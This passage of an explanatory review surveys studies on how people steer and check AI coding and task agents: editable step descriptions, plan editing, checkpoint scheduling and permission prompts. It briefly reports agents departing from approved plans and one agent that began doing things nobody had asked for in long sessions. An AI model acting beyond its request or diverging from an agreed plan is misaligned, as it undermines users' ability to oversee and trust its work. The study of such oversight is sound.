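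The cost of rereading grows quickly with the length of the program. Suppose a program has *n* steps, each with a chance *p* of needing a correction, and the user corrects them one at a time after seeing the whole program. There will be *n* × *p* corrections on average, and each leaves about (*n* − 1)/2 later steps to reread. The expected total is

*p* × *n* × (*n* − 1)/2 steps.

If one step in five needs correcting, a user rereads 1.2 steps on average in a 4-step program and 38 in a 20-step program. The longer program has five times as many steps but takes about 32 times as much rereading. A user who catches every mistake as soon as it appears avoids this rereading, which is the best argument for Stepwise. Another solution is to rewrite only the step the user changed.

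### Rewriting only the step that changed

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, lends itself to this. A query consists of clauses with distinct jobs, such as choosing a table, filtering its rows or sorting them. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, present a system called STEPS that describes each clause in a sentence. For the Nivea request, the description might read:

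1. In table products.
2. Keep the records where the brand is Nivea.
3. Sort the records by rating in descending order, and return the first five.
4. Return the product name.

The user changes the second sentence to "Keep the records where the brand contains Nivea", and STEPS rewrites the matching clause and puts it back into the query. The other clauses normally stay the same. For simple edits, such as a different column name, the system changes the query directly. For other edits, it uses a model trained to turn one sentence into one clause. This model produced exactly the right clause in 90.6% of tests.

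STEPS uses fixed rules to produce the descriptions from the query itself, in the order the database carries out the clauses. A user who reads "the brand is Nivea" can therefore be confident that the query contains that condition. In Stepwise and Phasewise, by contrast, a language model writes the assumptions first and may not follow them.

Tian and colleagues tested STEPS with 24 people, 10 of whom had never used SQL. Participants had ten minutes with each of three tools to work through eight tasks. Of the other two tools, MISP let them correct a query by answering yes-or-no questions, and DIY let them do so by choosing from drop-down menus. People completed an average of 5.7 tasks correctly with STEPS, compared with 3.5 with DIY and 1.7 with MISP. Of the queries they considered finished, 86% were correct with STEPS, 68% with DIY and 57% with MISP.

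This is much better evidence of improved correctness than the Kazemitabaar experiment provides, but it comes from a comparison with weaker alternatives. Menus and yes-or-no questions can't express many corrections, so people sometimes found an error they couldn't fix. The experiment shows that editing steps freely works better than these restricted forms of feedback, but not that it works better than telling a chatbot what's wrong.

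People using STEPS still accepted a wrong query about one time in seven. Accuracy reached 97.9% in a separate test with a simulated user, a program that knew the right answer, found every wrong step and described the correction clearly. The tests used different sets of tasks, so the gap doesn't measure human error alone, but it suggests that noticing the wrong step is often harder than repairing it.

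*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later system, kept the editable sentences. To help users notice errors, it also highlighted the data each sentence refers to and showed the result after each step. In a study with 30 people, 85% of the queries finished with SQLucid were correct, compared with 67% for DIY and 56% for MISP. These figures are almost identical to those for STEPS. The two studies also share several researchers, the comparison tools and the source of the tasks, so the second shouldn't count as an independent replication.

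SQLucid's more informative experiment removed features one at a time. Its eight participants finished an average of 4.9 of 8 tasks with the editable text alone and 6.4 with all the features. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 81.6% with the text alone to 84.3% with everything. These numbers are rough because the sample was so small, but the extra views seem to have helped people work faster more than they helped them catch errors. The views also made people more confident. In the larger study, people rated their confidence in their final queries at 6.42 out of 7 on average, although 15% of those queries were wrong.

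### Describing code in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet users often can't read code, so a description may be their only way to check how the AI reached its answer. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) tested a method called grounded abstraction matching. The AI turns a request into Python code and runs it, and fixed rules then translate the code back into a list of steps. The user never sees the code. The steps describe what the code did and give an example of how to phrase a request that the AI will understand.

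One task involved a list of astronauts, with the hours each had spent in space and the missions they flew. When asked for the average mission length, the AI might divide the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the missions column. This works for Space Shuttle missions, whose names begin with those letters, but it misses others, such as Apollo 11. A user can read in the description that the program counts "STS", see the mistake, and ask the AI to count missions by the commas between them instead.

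Unlike STEPS, this system sends the edited steps back to the AI as a new request, and the AI rewrites the whole program. When Liu and colleagues resubmitted the steps without editing them, the new program gave the same output as the old one about 85% of the time. In the other 15% or so, the result changed even though the description was accurate, so a user who corrects one step can't assume that the others still work as before.

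In the experiment, 12 people used this system and 12 used one that gave general advice, such as to break the task into steps and specify the type of output. Everyone solved all three tasks, so the experiment couldn't show whether the system improved correctness. The group with descriptions took 32 minutes 38 seconds on average and the other group took 27 minutes 51 seconds. The groups didn't differ significantly in time, number of requests or reported workload.

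When the AI had solved only part of a task, people who could read descriptions of what it had done were more likely to recognise this and build on it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. They also said the descriptions made them trust the results more. Everybody solved the tasks, so it is hard to tell whether that trust was justified.

### Letting the programmer choose the steps

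In all the systems so far, the AI or its code determines the steps, but in *CoLadder* (Yen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) programmers do this themselves. The programmer builds a tree of short prompts, such as "Train regression model" with "Partition the dataset" beneath it. Each prompt corresponds to a piece of code. When the programmer edits, moves or deletes a prompt, the system updates the matching code and anything else that has to change. It also updates the prompt when the programmer edits the code, which is meant to avoid the outdated descriptions that troubled users of Stepwise and Phasewise.

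Twelve experienced programmers did one task with CoLadder and one with an editor that suggested code the way GitHub Copilot does. They had up to 12 minutes for each. With CoLadder, six finished correctly, one finished with an error and five didn't finish. With the Copilot-style editor, three finished correctly, three finished with an error and six didn't finish.

The direction of the results is encouraging, particularly the fall in wrong programs that people considered finished. But that fall was a difference of two people, and each person did only one task per tool. CoLadder was also slower, averaging 11.74 minutes compared with 10.05 (*p* = .040). Yen and colleagues had expected this, since they wanted people to spend more time planning. The slowdown may be larger than measured, because nobody could take longer than 12 minutes.

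Participants rated their control over the AI at 6 out of 7 with CoLadder and 3 with the ordinary editor. Their confidence that the code was correct didn't differ significantly, so there was no clear evidence that an interface that feels better to use also inflates confidence, but 12 people are too few to conclude much. Yen and colleagues recruited only experienced programmers because beginners often struggle to work out the steps. Beginners would probably find it easier to correct steps proposed by an AI than to invent their own.

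### Why short programs may suit the method better

A database query or spreadsheet calculation often has a handful of steps that run in order. Most software is harder to describe as a list of steps, because one function may call another in a different file, and a change in one place can break something far away. A short description has to leave out many of these connections, and a complete one may take as long to read as the code.

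*Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification*, by Tang, Smith and colleagues (2025), applied the idea to ordinary programming. Fifteen developers, five of them professionals, changed existing programs that mostly used tools they didn't know well. They could select some code and tell the AI what to change, or have it summarise the code in one to three sentences and edit the summary. For example, a developer could swap one function for another in the summary's description of a neural network layer, and the AI would change the code to match.

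Developers succeeded in 93.0% of the subtasks where they only edited summaries, 84.2% of those where they only gave direct instructions, and 80.0% of those where they used both. These percentages are consistent with a total of 135 subtasks, with 3 failures among 43 for summaries and 9 among 57 for direct instructions. The study was designed to find out how developers choose a method, and it can't establish which works better because they chose for themselves. They may have edited summaries when the change was small and switched methods when the first one failed, which would lower the success rate for subtasks where they used both.

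Developers found summaries more helpful for understanding code and direct instructions easier for specifying a change. They liked editing a summary when the change was small, because the unchanged sentences indicated what the AI should leave alone. For larger changes they preferred direct instructions, because they didn't have to read and edit a long summary. Ratings of control didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

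Longer summaries can also give the AI contradictory instructions. One developer pointed out that when a summary mentions something several times, the user may change only some of the mentions. Short summaries avoid this but may omit the detail that needs changing, and some developers couldn't tell where in the summary their change belonged.

Another reason is that SQL has few enough constructions for fixed rules to describe every clause accurately. Liu and colleagues' rules covered only part of Python and its main data analysis library, and failed to produce a description for 13 of 159 requests. Tang and colleagues used a language model to summarise arbitrary code. This works in any programming language but doesn't guarantee that each sentence matches the code exactly, so the user has to check the description as well as the program.

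These differences may explain why the clearest gains in correctness come from SQL, although the SQL studies also used the weakest baselines. A fair test would give people short and long programs with the same kinds of planted defects, and compare editable steps with a chat system that also has editable code. For long programs, the steps would probably need to be larger than a clause or a line, closer to the plans that developers now agree on with coding agents before work begins.

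## Agreeing a plan and redirecting the agent while it works

A plan lets a person correct an agent's approach before the agent writes any code. For example, if the gym's agent proposes to merge overlapping bookings, the programmer can add a sentence saying that back-to-back classes should stay separate.

Agreeing a plan saves effort only if people notice its errors and omissions and the agent then follows it. Studies have found problems with both.

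### From a draft to an accepted plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. If a request is unclear, the agent first asks a question. It then shows its plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and presses a button to accept the plan. If the agent gets stuck later, it drafts a new plan and asks the user to approve that too.

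Cocoa (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024), a system for researchers who work with scientific literature, puts the plan inside the user's document. The user highlights a question and chooses one of several plans that the agent proposes. They can edit the steps like any bulleted list and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. A researcher might have the agent search for papers but decide themselves which ones matter. The steps can run one at a time, so the researcher can remove irrelevant papers from the search results before the next step uses them. Unlike in Phasewise, the user can change the plan after seeing some results.

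Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat window in a study of 16 researchers. Both used the same AI model and search tools, and participants worked on open questions from their own projects. They found it easier to steer Cocoa towards something helpful, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat (*p* = .005). Ease of use didn't differ significantly. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed and accepted most of the rest as proposed.

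Participants spent 54% of the session reading output when they used chat and 34% when they used Cocoa. With Cocoa, they spent more time correcting intermediate results or doing steps themselves. That could mean they checked the work more actively, or that they read it less carefully. The tasks had no correct answers to settle this, and ratings of the output's usefulness didn't differ significantly between the two tools.

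Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week. In the laboratory, people had given nearly every step to the agent, and one said there wasn't time to do any themselves. Over the week, they did more steps themselves, such as close reading and working out their main argument. Short experiments may therefore exaggerate how much people want to delegate, although the seven who agreed to continue may have been the most enthusiastic participants.

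Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions that required web searches, files or code, with a language model playing the user. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each question. This is weak evidence for planning together, because the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, which could account for much of the gain. Mozannar and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in whenever they like. I doubt that it is a lower bound, because real users rarely have notes on the solution.

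They also watched 12 people use the system to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium prices at the same time. Many edited the plans, usually to add personal preferences, and found this easy. Three were disappointed when the agent didn't act on their changes. People also didn't always intervene when they could. One participant noticed that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and decided to "just trust it".

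### Whether editing improves the plan

The largest experiment on this question, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), used everyday tasks instead of programming. The researchers recruited 248 people online to oversee an agent on six simulated tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. They randomly assigned participants to groups that could edit the agent's plan, correct its actions as it worked, do both or do neither. Three of the tasks started with a correct plan and three with a flawed one.

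In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and exchange 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the system could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one of them. None of the people who had to accept this plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it.

Editing a plan that was already correct often made it worse. The average quality of these plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions that followed. Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct when people edited neither the plan nor the actions, and 56% were correct when they edited both, which isn't a significant difference.

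Overall, being able to edit plans also didn't make people better at telling good plans from bad. In the groups that couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan. The groups that could edit found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and they were less confident in the plans.

A simple calculation shows when editing is worthwhile. Let *w* be the share of plans with a flaw, *r* the chance that a user repairs a flawed plan, and *s* the chance that they spoil a sound one. If both outcomes matter equally, editing improves results on average when

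*w* × *r* > (1 − *w*) × *s*.

As an invented example, suppose users repair 30% of flawed plans and spoil 10% of sound ones. Editing then helps overall only if more than a quarter of plans are flawed. If only 5% are flawed, users repair about 1.5 plans in every hundred and spoil 9.5. As agents get better at planning, it becomes more important for users to leave a plan alone unless they have a definite reason to change it.

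The rates from this experiment probably don't carry over to programming. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and the rule of one action per step turned some reasonable edits into errors. Participants also had little knowledge to add, since everything the agent needed was in the task description. A developer often knows things the agent doesn't, such as which of several workable approaches the company prefers. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used planning to tell the agent this.

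The misplaced trust seems more likely to carry over to software plans. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly organised and covered most of the request. A software plan can have both qualities and still omit an important case.

### When the agent departs from the plan

Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study also relied on the plan after the agent had finished, treating it as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judging the code largely by whether the plan looked good. One didn't care what the agent did along the way and said, "I just look at the plan". This is understandable, since reading the code may take an hour and reading the plan two minutes.

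Suppose the gym's agent proposes, "Merge bookings that overlap, but keep back-to-back classes separate." The programmer approves, but the agent writes the program with `<=` instead of `<`, so it merges back-to-back yoga and spinning classes into one. A programmer who rereads only the plan will find the correct rule there and may become more confident in the faulty code.

One of the everyday tasks involved one person's trip to Japan, which had to include the deer park in Nara on 4 October and several other sights, with a limit on hotel prices. The agent's plan was correct, but it often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Only 6% of results were right when people left the agent to work alone. When they could correct its actions but not the plan, 23% were right, so even then most people missed the problem or failed to fix it.

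He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted 717 cases in which the agent had a fully correct plan, and 235 of them ended in a wrong result. Most of these failures probably came from the trip, so the figures are a poor estimate of how often agents depart from sound plans. In about half of the 235, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce an action the system could run. Current coding agents should rarely fail in that second way, and the failure is usually obvious when they do. A wrong detail, such as the gym's `<=`, is harder to spot.

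A plan is still useful for review if the developer treats it as a list of things to check. The sentence about back-to-back classes suggests a test with two such classes. The developer can run it in seconds, without having to trust that the agent followed the plan.

### Putting the AI's choices to the user

Programmers can also approve a plan too easily because it leaves out choices the agent will have to make. "Merge overlapping bookings" sounds complete, and a programmer may not realise that the agent will have to choose what counts as an overlap. Some interfaces therefore show people these choices.

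*HiLDe*, a coding assistant built by Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), does this for small pieces of code. A language model writes code in fragments called tokens, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. An ordinary coding assistant shows only the finished suggestion, but HiLDe also uses the most likely alternatives. The model completes the line with each alternative, and a second model explains how the result would differ and how much that matters. HiLDe then highlights the few places where another choice would make a significant difference.

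For example, a programmer might ask for code that stores users' passwords. The model's code scrambles them with SHA-256, a fast method, and HiLDe highlights this choice. The alternatives include scrypt, which needs a lot of memory and so makes passwords much harder for an attacker to guess. If the programmer selects scrypt, HiLDe generates ten new versions of the code that follows and keeps the one most like the original, because people in early trials didn't expect one choice to change the rest of their code.

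Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, completed two short tasks involving security with HiLDe and two with a more conventional assistant, which used the same model and offered up to five complete suggestions. Their code had an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities with HiLDe and 3.89 with the conventional assistant, a reduction of 31% (*p* = .01). Participants also made 42 deliberate repairs to insecure suggestions, 71% of them with HiLDe.

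Participants spent an average of 76 seconds considering a suggestion before they accepted it, compared with 36 seconds when using the conventional assistant. The tasks also took about two minutes longer, although that difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .053).

Participants didn't feel more in control with HiLDe, and their confidence and reported workload barely changed. People felt more in control with Stepwise, but there was little evidence that they caught more errors. A researcher relying on ratings of control would have chosen Stepwise and missed the benefit of HiLDe.

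Anaya González and colleagues picked tasks on which the model tended to write insecure code, so the reduction would probably be smaller in ordinary programming. Code written with HiLDe also still had vulnerabilities. In one task, the program had to check that a file was inside a permitted folder. An attacker could get around the check with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, and none of the people using HiLDe prevented this. The supplied tests didn't help, since the programs passed them in 70 of the 72 attempts. HiLDe can offer only alternatives to which the model assigns a high probability, so it is less able to help when the secure option isn't among them.

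An agent that edits several files makes too many choices of this size for anyone to review. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that instead asks the programmer about each larger design decision and keeps the answers in a list called a Decision Bank. The agent writes code from this list, and the programmer also uses it when checking how the program behaves.

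For the gym, one entry might be "Do back-to-back classes count as overlapping?" People are less likely to overlook a direct question than a gap in a plan, and the answer gives them something specific to check later. But if the agent assumes that back-to-back classes overlap, without identifying this as a decision, it won't include the question.

### Redirecting, rewinding or starting again

People often learn what they want only after seeing some results. Several of Cocoa's users changed the later steps of a plan because of what an earlier search had found. Magentic-UI lets users pause the agent at any time and send it new instructions, or take over its web browser, make a correction and hand back control.

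Somebody has to notice that an agent has gone wrong before they can redirect it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied treated an unusually long run as a warning sign, and some evidence supports this. When Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on a large set of web tasks, the median time was 114 seconds for the tasks it got right and 237 seconds for those it got wrong. Harder tasks probably take longer and fail more often anyway, but a long run can be a useful warning whatever the reason. Run time won't reveal a mistake the agent makes quickly, such as the `<=`.

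Two of the 17 developers found it unreliable to tell an agent what it got wrong and let it continue. One said that an agent "doesn't get back on track" even when given the right information, so they stopped it, improved the original prompt and started again. The other noticed that after they had worked with the same agent for thirty minutes to an hour, it began doing things nobody had asked for.

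A plausible explanation is that a language model generates each response from the conversation so far, which still contains the mistaken assumption and the work that followed from it. A correction adds one message to a long record that mostly conflicts with it. Starting again removes that record, and the developer can write a better request after seeing how the agent misread the first one, but they also lose everything the agent got right.

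AGDebugger, a research tool presented at the CHI conference in 2025, lets a user rewind a group of agents by editing an earlier message and rerunning them from that point. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI asked for something similar, so that they could fix a step that had gone wrong while they weren't watching. Cocoa's users could already do this, and one kept a literature search that they knew was good and reran only the step after it.

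Suppose an agent works through five ten-minute stages, and the developer discovers at the end that it made a wrong assumption in the fourth. Starting again takes the agent 50 minutes, while rewinding to the start of the fourth stage and redoing the work from there takes 20. Rewinding also spares the developer from rereading the first three stages, because they haven't changed.

But rewinding the conversation doesn't necessarily undo what the agent did. If the agent changed files in the fourth stage, the tool has to restore those too, and it can't take back an email the agent has sent. Rewinding also discards later work that may have been fine. Some of Cocoa's users wanted to keep old steps for reference after the system had replaced them. Developers who prefer to restart may partly be reacting to tools that make going back difficult. Two people's accounts also aren't enough to show that restarting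 works better.

### What people understand of code they didn't write

To steer an agent in any of these ways, people need to know enough about the program to say what should change. Delegation may make that harder. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. The students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know they would be asked about their code afterwards.

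The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants. The first was an agent that edited the student's files and showed each change for approval. The second was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so the students had to write the program themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more requirements.

Students then answered 12 questions about their own program. They could no longer see it, apart from the snippets included in some questions.

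| Question | Average score with agent | Average score with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap, in recognising which of two equivalent versions is in the file, is the least worrying, because people naturally recognise code they typed and a reviewer can do a good job without remembering which version was used. The gap in explaining what a snippet is for matters more, since the students had the code in front of them. Predicting the effect of a change is probably the closest of the four tasks to steering an agent, and the groups scored almost the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who use an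 agent still learn how the program behaves.

Next, all students used the restricted chatbot to extend their game. They had 20 minutes to let players win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, though they should have scored much lower if they had been unable to work with their own code. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so a sizeable difference in either direction remains possible.

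Balepur and colleagues think that two effects cancelled out. In their statistical model, the agent group gained about 18 points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the quiz results because the researchers randomly assigned the assistants but not how well each student understood the code. They adjusted for a short test of programming knowledge, which may not capture everything that affects both a student's understanding and their score.

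Students knew that the agent had left them with a weaker understanding of the code, and their ratings of how well they understood it tracked their quiz scores. They judged their understanding more accurately than METR's developers judged their own speed. They still wanted to use an agent, and one asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if AI can build it? Even students who had used the chatbot rated their preference for an agent in future tasks at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot.

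Careful review may preserve some understanding. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the quiz, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by sending another prompt. But the careful reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, and their average was still below the chatbot group's.

### How much to delegate

One argument for delegating more is that people get more done. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, too, students got more done with an agent, and in less time. Supervising the agent uses up some of the time saved. One person who tried Magentic-UI said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". People can also make an agent's work worse, as those who edited the correct alarm plan did.

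Weaker understanding also matters less if an agent will make the later changes. Balepur and colleagues had students extend their code without an agent. That task is relevant to a developer who may lose access to an agent or has to explain the code to colleagues, but someone building a website for fun may never face either situation.

Experienced developers nevertheless tend to keep a good deal of control. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Dhanorkar and colleagues, found through field observations and a survey that they rarely "vibe code", which means letting the AI write the program with little attention to the code itself. They steer the agent repeatedly and edit its output because they consider the result of a single prompt unreliable. The study recorded what professionals thought of the agents they had in 2025, when many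 of them were also answerable for the result. It doesn't show that their control produced better code, and their reason for it gets weaker as agents improve.

Without delegation, some people would have no program. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a healthcare practice's system, including its scheduling and payroll. She couldn't have written it herself, and she couldn't realistically read all the code. One agent wrote the code and others reviewed it. She approved the approach before the work began, tried each change on a private copy of the system and decided what went live. The agents had no access to the practice's real data.

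This arrangement kept the important decisions with her and worked well for features she could try herself, but less well for anything she couldn't see. Several automatic monitors confirmed that parts of the backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. Another monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

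A single case can't show whether she ended up with more defects than a trained developer would have. It does suggest that the risk of delegating depends heavily on whether the person can check the result directly. She could check a schedule by looking at it, but she could only be sure a backup worked by restoring it.

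## Choosing when the agent should stop for a check

An agent that stops too often wastes the programmer's attention, but one that stops too rarely may build a lot of work on a mistake. Suppose the gym's agent sorts the bookings, merges overlapping ones, prints the timetable and writes the code that emails it to members. If it misreads "overlapping" and stops only at the end, the programmer has to search four steps for the mistake, and the agent has to redo the merge, the timetable and the email code. If it stops after every step, the programmer spends time checking a sorted list that was almost certainly fine.

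After a stop, the developer also needs time to get back to other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research on developers interrupted by on-screen messages, who needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover when fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes in architecture and security tasks. A ten-second question can therefore take up much more of the developer's time if they have moved on to something else.

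### A model of when to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise existing AI agents on tasks such as planning a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same cycle. They confirmed whether the result was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one, then corrected the agent, which redid the work from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

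The model looks for the stops that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. It uses the following quantities, in simplified notation:

- *N* is the number of steps in the task.
- *i* is the last step the user has confirmed (0 at the start), and *j* is the step after which the agent will next stop.
- *p*(*m*) is the chance that the agent gets step *m* right if everything before it is right.
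- *C*(*j*) is the time the user takes to confirm the work at step *j*.
- *D*(*m*) is the time the user takes to inspect step *m* when looking for an error.
- *F*(*m*) is the time the user takes to tell the agent how to correct step *m*.
- *R*(*m*) is the time the agent takes to redo step *m*.
- *A*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that all the steps after *i*, up to and including *j*, are right. It is the product of their *p* values.
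- *E*(*i*, *m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong step after *i*, which equals *A*(*i*, *m* − 1) × (1 − *p*(*m*)).
- *T*(*i*, *j*) is the expected time to finish from step *i* if the next stop is at *j*.
- *V*(*i*) is the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) for any possible next stop *j*.

The expected time is then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C*(*j*) + *A*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *E*(*i*, *m*) × [*D*(*i* + 1) + … + *D*(*m*) + *F*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + … + *R*(*j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)],

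where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

Each confirmation takes the user time, whether or not the steps are right. If all the steps are right, the task continues from *j*. If step *m* is the first wrong one, the user inspects every step from the last confirmed one up to *m* and corrects the agent. The agent then redoes everything from *m* to *j*. The user now knows that the steps before *m* are right, so the task continues from *m* − 1. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt, which takes the same time under any schedule.

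*V* appears on both sides of the formula, so Zhou and colleagues calculate it backwards from the last step, *N*. Nothing remains to be done after that step, so *V*(*N*) is 0. From step *N* − 1, the agent can stop only at *N*, which gives *V*(*N* − 1). From *N* − 2, it can stop at *N* − 1 or at *N*, and the algorithm calculates the time for each and keeps the shorter. It continues back to the start. A 16-step task requires only 136 calculations, so a tool could easily repeat them whenever the plan changes.

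### A task with two steps

A two-step example, which applies the paper's published formula to a case the paper doesn't include, illustrates the trade-off. Both steps have the same chance *p* of being right, and confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Zhou and colleagues point out that correction time can be left out because the user has to correct every error, no matter when it is found.

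Start with only the second step left to confirm. The user spends one unit confirming it. If it is wrong, they spend another unit inspecting it, the agent spends one redoing it, and they are back where they started:

*V*(1) = 1 + (1 − *p*) × (2 + *V*(1)), so *V*(1) = (3 − 2*p*)/*p*.

If the agent stops after each step, the total time *S* is

*S* = 1 + *p* × *V*(1) + (1 − *p*) × (2 + *S*), so *S* = (6 − 4*p*)/*p*.

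If it stops only at the end, an error in the first step costs one inspection and two redone steps, while an error in only the second costs two inspections and one redone step. The total time *L* is

*L* = 1 + (1 − *p*) × (3 + *L*) + *p*(1 − *p*) × (3 + *V*(1)), so *L* = (7 − 5*p* − *p*²)/*p*.

| Chance that a step is right | Stop after each step | Stop only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
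| 0.618 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 0.9 | 2.67 | 1.88 |
| 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.08 |

The early stop saves one unit if the first step is wrong, because the agent hasn't yet built the second step on it. It also saves one unit if only the second step is wrong, because the user needn't inspect the first again. But it adds a confirmation whenever the first step is right. The early stop is therefore worthwhile when (1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, which is true when *p* is below about 0.618.

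This changes a lot if the user has to stop doing something else for each confirmation. If a confirmation then takes three units instead of one, the early stop is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.30.

### What the experiment tested

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's schedule with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled an online shopping basket, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. None of the tasks involved code. Each person did each type of task twice, once with stops scheduled using the model and once with a single check at the end. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers fixed the agent's speed and where it went wrong, basing the errors on failures they had seen in real agents.

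With the model's stops, tasks took an average of 229 seconds instead of 265, a 13.54% reduction. The saving was about 29% when the error came early in the task and 2% when it came in the middle. With late errors, the extra stops made the task 4.5% slower. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate stops.

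The 13.54% saving applies to tasks that contain an error, because every trial in this comparison had one. Each participant also did one error-free trial, but only so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time. At the error rates the researchers gave the model, the agent would complete about a third of tasks without a mistake, and extra stops could only slow those down. The average saving over all tasks should therefore be smaller.

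Participants also had nothing else to do during a session of about 15 minutes, which probably partly explains why 77% of them disagreed that the stops disrupted their work. Each stop would be more disruptive for a developer who starts an agent and turns to another project. The experiment also compared the model's stops only with a single check at the end, so it can't show that they work better than evenly spaced stops or than letting users pause the agent whenever they like.

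### When agents improve and people miss errors

The best number of stops falls quickly as agents become more reliable. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that their model's schedule had a stop at nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance or less of being right, and only one stop, at the end, when the chance was 99%. At 99%, about 15% of tasks would contain an error, but finding and repairing it afterwards takes less time on average than checking along the way.

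The model may lead to too many stops in coding, because it assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake by itself, whereas coding agents often fix their own crashes. But *p* is the chance that a step is what the user wanted, which is lower than the chance that the code runs. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. A turn in a real session may contain many steps, so this figure doesn't give a value for *p*, but it suggests that agents often miss what people want.

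A more serious problem is that the model assumes the user notices any error at a stop and then finds the first wrong step. In the first study, Zhou and colleagues' participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials, and in the laboratory study described earlier, only one person in 12 caught the gym program's `<=`. Once the user has confirmed a step, the model treats everything before it as right. A user who misses an error at one stop and notices trouble at the next will therefore search only the later steps and not find the original mistake.

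More stops could still help people who sometimes miss errors by giving them another chance. Someone who has a 50% chance of catching an error at each of two stops would miss it at both only a quarter of the time, if the two checks are independent. But they may not be. A programmer who hasn't thought of back-to-back classes will probably overlook them both times, and one who has already approved the merging step may not look at it again. As in the earlier break-even calculation, the value of a stop depends on how likely the check is to find the defect, and that chance may fall as the number of stops rises.

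### Stopping before risky actions

An agent can't fix some mistakes by redoing the work, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest mandatory stops before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

Coding agents already have a version of this, the permission prompt, in which the agent asks whether it may do something, such as run a command or edit a file. At a checkpoint, the agent instead asks whether the work so far is right. If the gym's agent asks to edit the booking file and the programmer says yes, they have authorised the edit without checking the `<=` in it.

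In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. More developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). A permission prompt may stop a risky command, but it will often fail to reveal that the agent has misunderstood the task.

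Approval prompts protect against damage only if people can tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate or missing user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. These are reports of things that went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

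### How often people approve and interrupt

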